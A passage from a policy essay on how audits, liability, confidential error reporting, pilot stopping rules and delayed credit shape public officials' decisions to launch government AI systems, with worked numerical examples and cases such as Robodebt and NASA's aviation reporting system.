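The threat is weakest for officials close to retirement. Suppose a retired official, with no next promotion at stake, loses only 3 when a fault comes to light. With a 90% chance of being traced, the expected loss is 0.27, slightly less than the 0.3 that the ministry official faced with no such liability.

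Exit audits also have a timing problem. Chinese city Party secretaries in the 2000s moved on after 3.4 years on average, so a fault that takes four years to appear would usually escape the audit. Auditors could instead check whether the official launched systems without the required tests, which is already visible when the official leaves. They would need to finish before the official's next appointment, because refusing a promotion is much easier than reversing one.

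Leaders have less reason to resist this design, since the burden falls mainly on their subordinates. Its main weakness is that leaders decide whom to pursue. Where patronage matters for promotion, an official with a powerful patron may reasonably expect auditors to leave old decisions alone, while a subordinate of the patron's rival would expect auditors to examine theirs. Accountability can also be slow without such favouritism. In the Robodebt case, the corruption findings came only after both officials had retired.

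### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Stronger penalties give officials more reason to hide faults. Aviation in the United States deals with this by protecting people who report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

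NASA is a good recipient for pilots' safety reports because it has no say over their careers. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft and training have improved too, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, since a rise can mean either more mistakes or more trust in the system.

China has tried broader protection for officials. In 2016 Xi Jinping asked the Party to distinguish mistakes officials make while trying something new from deliberate violations, and Party guidance in 2018 told local authorities to tolerate honest errors. Longgang's list of innovation failures that carry no liability has a similar aim.

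The effect of tolerance depends on whether the official already leans toward caution or risk. If tolerance halved the ministry official's career loss to 5, the expected loss would be 1.5 even if the system were certain to fail. With gains still at 2, that official would launch any system, like the gambling mayor in the promotion tournament.

The city official after a benefits scandal had the opposite problem, refusing any system with more than a 3.3% chance of failure when the best limit for the public was 12%. Cutting that official's career loss from failure from 30 to about 8 would raise the limit to roughly 12%. Tolerating failure therefore helps most in departments where recent failures have frightened officials, and does the most harm where superiors already judge officials by how many systems they launch.

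A government could reduce the danger by protecting only officials who ran the required tests and reported faults promptly. Leaders readily adopt a general tolerance of failure because it brings them more launches. Confidential reporting would bring them a growing list of embarrassing faults, and they would have to not interfere with it.

### Pilots that can end

A stopping rule specifies, before a pilot begins, what result will end it. Drug trials often have one. Such a rule helps because officials can agree on what counts as failure much more easily before they have a system to defend.

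Suppose a city pilots its benefits model on 1,600 applications that caseworkers have confirmed as correct, half from each of two groups. The city expects the model to wrongly flag 10% of each group, or 80 people per group. Chance alone would typically make the two groups' counts differ by about 12, so the city promises to stop if they differ by more than 24. A fair model would fail this test in about one pilot in 20. A model that wrongly flagged 15% of one group and 10% of the other would fail about nine times in ten. If the pilot covered only 400 applications and the limit were 12, the same biased model would fail fewer than four times in ten.

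An official who wants to launch could therefore choose a pilot too small to reveal any problems, or a limit that no system would exceed. An outsider should check the rule, and the city should publish it before the first application arrives.

American agencies do not have to set such a rule. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum safety practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. Agencies must also let people opt out when possible and follow the safety practices where feasible. None of these conditions specifies a result that would end the pilot. Looser rules are reasonable for a well-run pilot, but if no result could end it, the agency is just launching the technology early.

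Limiting officials' options can also make them better informed. Liu's *Constraining to Motivate* models an official who can keep things as they are or make a moderate or radical reform. The official can put effort into finding out which option is right. Some officials want what their superior wants, and others always prefer to change as little as possible. The superior sees the choice but not whether it was right, then decides whether to retain the official.

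An official who is free to choose tends to pick the moderate reform without finding out which option is right. Doing nothing makes an official look opposed to reform, even when it is correct, so the moderate option is safer. Suppose doing nothing, the moderate reform and the radical reform sit at 0, 1 and 3 on a scale, and the damage from a wrong choice is the square of its distance from the right one. If the radical reform is right, choosing the moderate one does damage of 4. With a 20% chance of that, finding out is worth 0.8 (20% of 4) to an official who shares the superior's aims. If finding out takes effort equivalent to damage of 0.9, the official won't bother. Someone with no job to protect would, because they would also be willing to do nothing when that was right.

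Suppose the superior rules out doing nothing. The moderate reform becomes the least ambitious choice, so the superior can treat it as a sign that the official dislikes change. If keeping the job is worth 2, an official who discovers that the radical reform is right gains 6 by avoiding the damage of 4 and keeping the job. Finding out is now worth 1.2 (20% of 6), which exceeds its cost of 0.9, so the official does it.

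The restriction does not always work. If finding out costs more than 1.2, the official still won't find out. Even at 0.9, officials can all keep choosing the moderate reform, with their superiors content to keep them. Liu mentions that Chinese local officials often copy reforms the centre has endorsed instead of studying local needs. The six districts' nearly identical OpenClaw subsidies resemble this behaviour.

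The model concerns officials who are too timid about reform, so applying it to AI takes some care. The safe choice for a city official is often to buy the software that other cities have bought. A mayor could refuse to accept other cities' purchases as a justification, so that officials have to test the software on local cases or reject it. They would then have a reason to find out whether it works, if they can afford a test and rejecting the software would not damage their careers.

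### Changing the credit as well as the blame

Signatures, independent auditors and lifelong liability make it more likely that people will trace a failure to the official, but for the ministry official that is not enough. The table adds two other changes. Dropping the adoption target removes the penalty for seeming to lag, and giving most of the credit only after an independent review cuts the immediate credit from 1 to 0.2. The last column shows the highest chance of failure at which the official would still launch.

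| Change | Gains from launching | Expected loss | Decision at a 10% chance of failure | Launches below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.3 | Launch | 67% |
| 90% chance of tracing the failure | 2 | 0.9 | Launch | 22% |
| 90% chance of tracing, no adoption target | 1 | 0.9 | Launch | 11% |
| No adoption target, delayed credit | 0.2 | 0.3 | Wait | 7% |
| All three | 0.2 | 0.9 | Wait | 2% |

In the June-or-December example, the best threshold for the public is 12% if a serious fault would cause €10 million of damage. Better tracing without an adoption target comes close to that, and adding delayed credit would make the official far too cautious. If the fault would cause €30 million of damage, the best threshold falls to 4%, between the last two rows. Delayed credit therefore suits systems that can stop payments or send police to someone's home, but there is little reason to delay credit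 for software that drafts letters.

The credit would also have to follow officials to their next post, as liability does in China. Otherwise an official who expects to leave within three years would see no benefit in delayed credit and might not start useful projects.

Delayed credit is probably the hardest of these changes to adopt, because leaders would have to wait for credit themselves. A mayor who makes a department wait for a review also has to wait to announce the launch, perhaps until after an election. The UAE's prime minister could drop speed from the criteria for ministers, but he has also promised the public a date. Independent checks have mostly come from bodies that get no credit for launches, such as Congress and the Gujarat High Court.

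Finance ministries might be willing to insist on a version of it, because they face a budget shortfall when promised savings never arrive. They could refuse to count any savings from an AI system until its pilot had ended. In Australia, that would have kept Robodebt's savings out of the May 2015 budget, so a bad pilot result that June would not have left the budget short. But a finance minister trying to balance this year's budget would be tempted to count the savings anyway.
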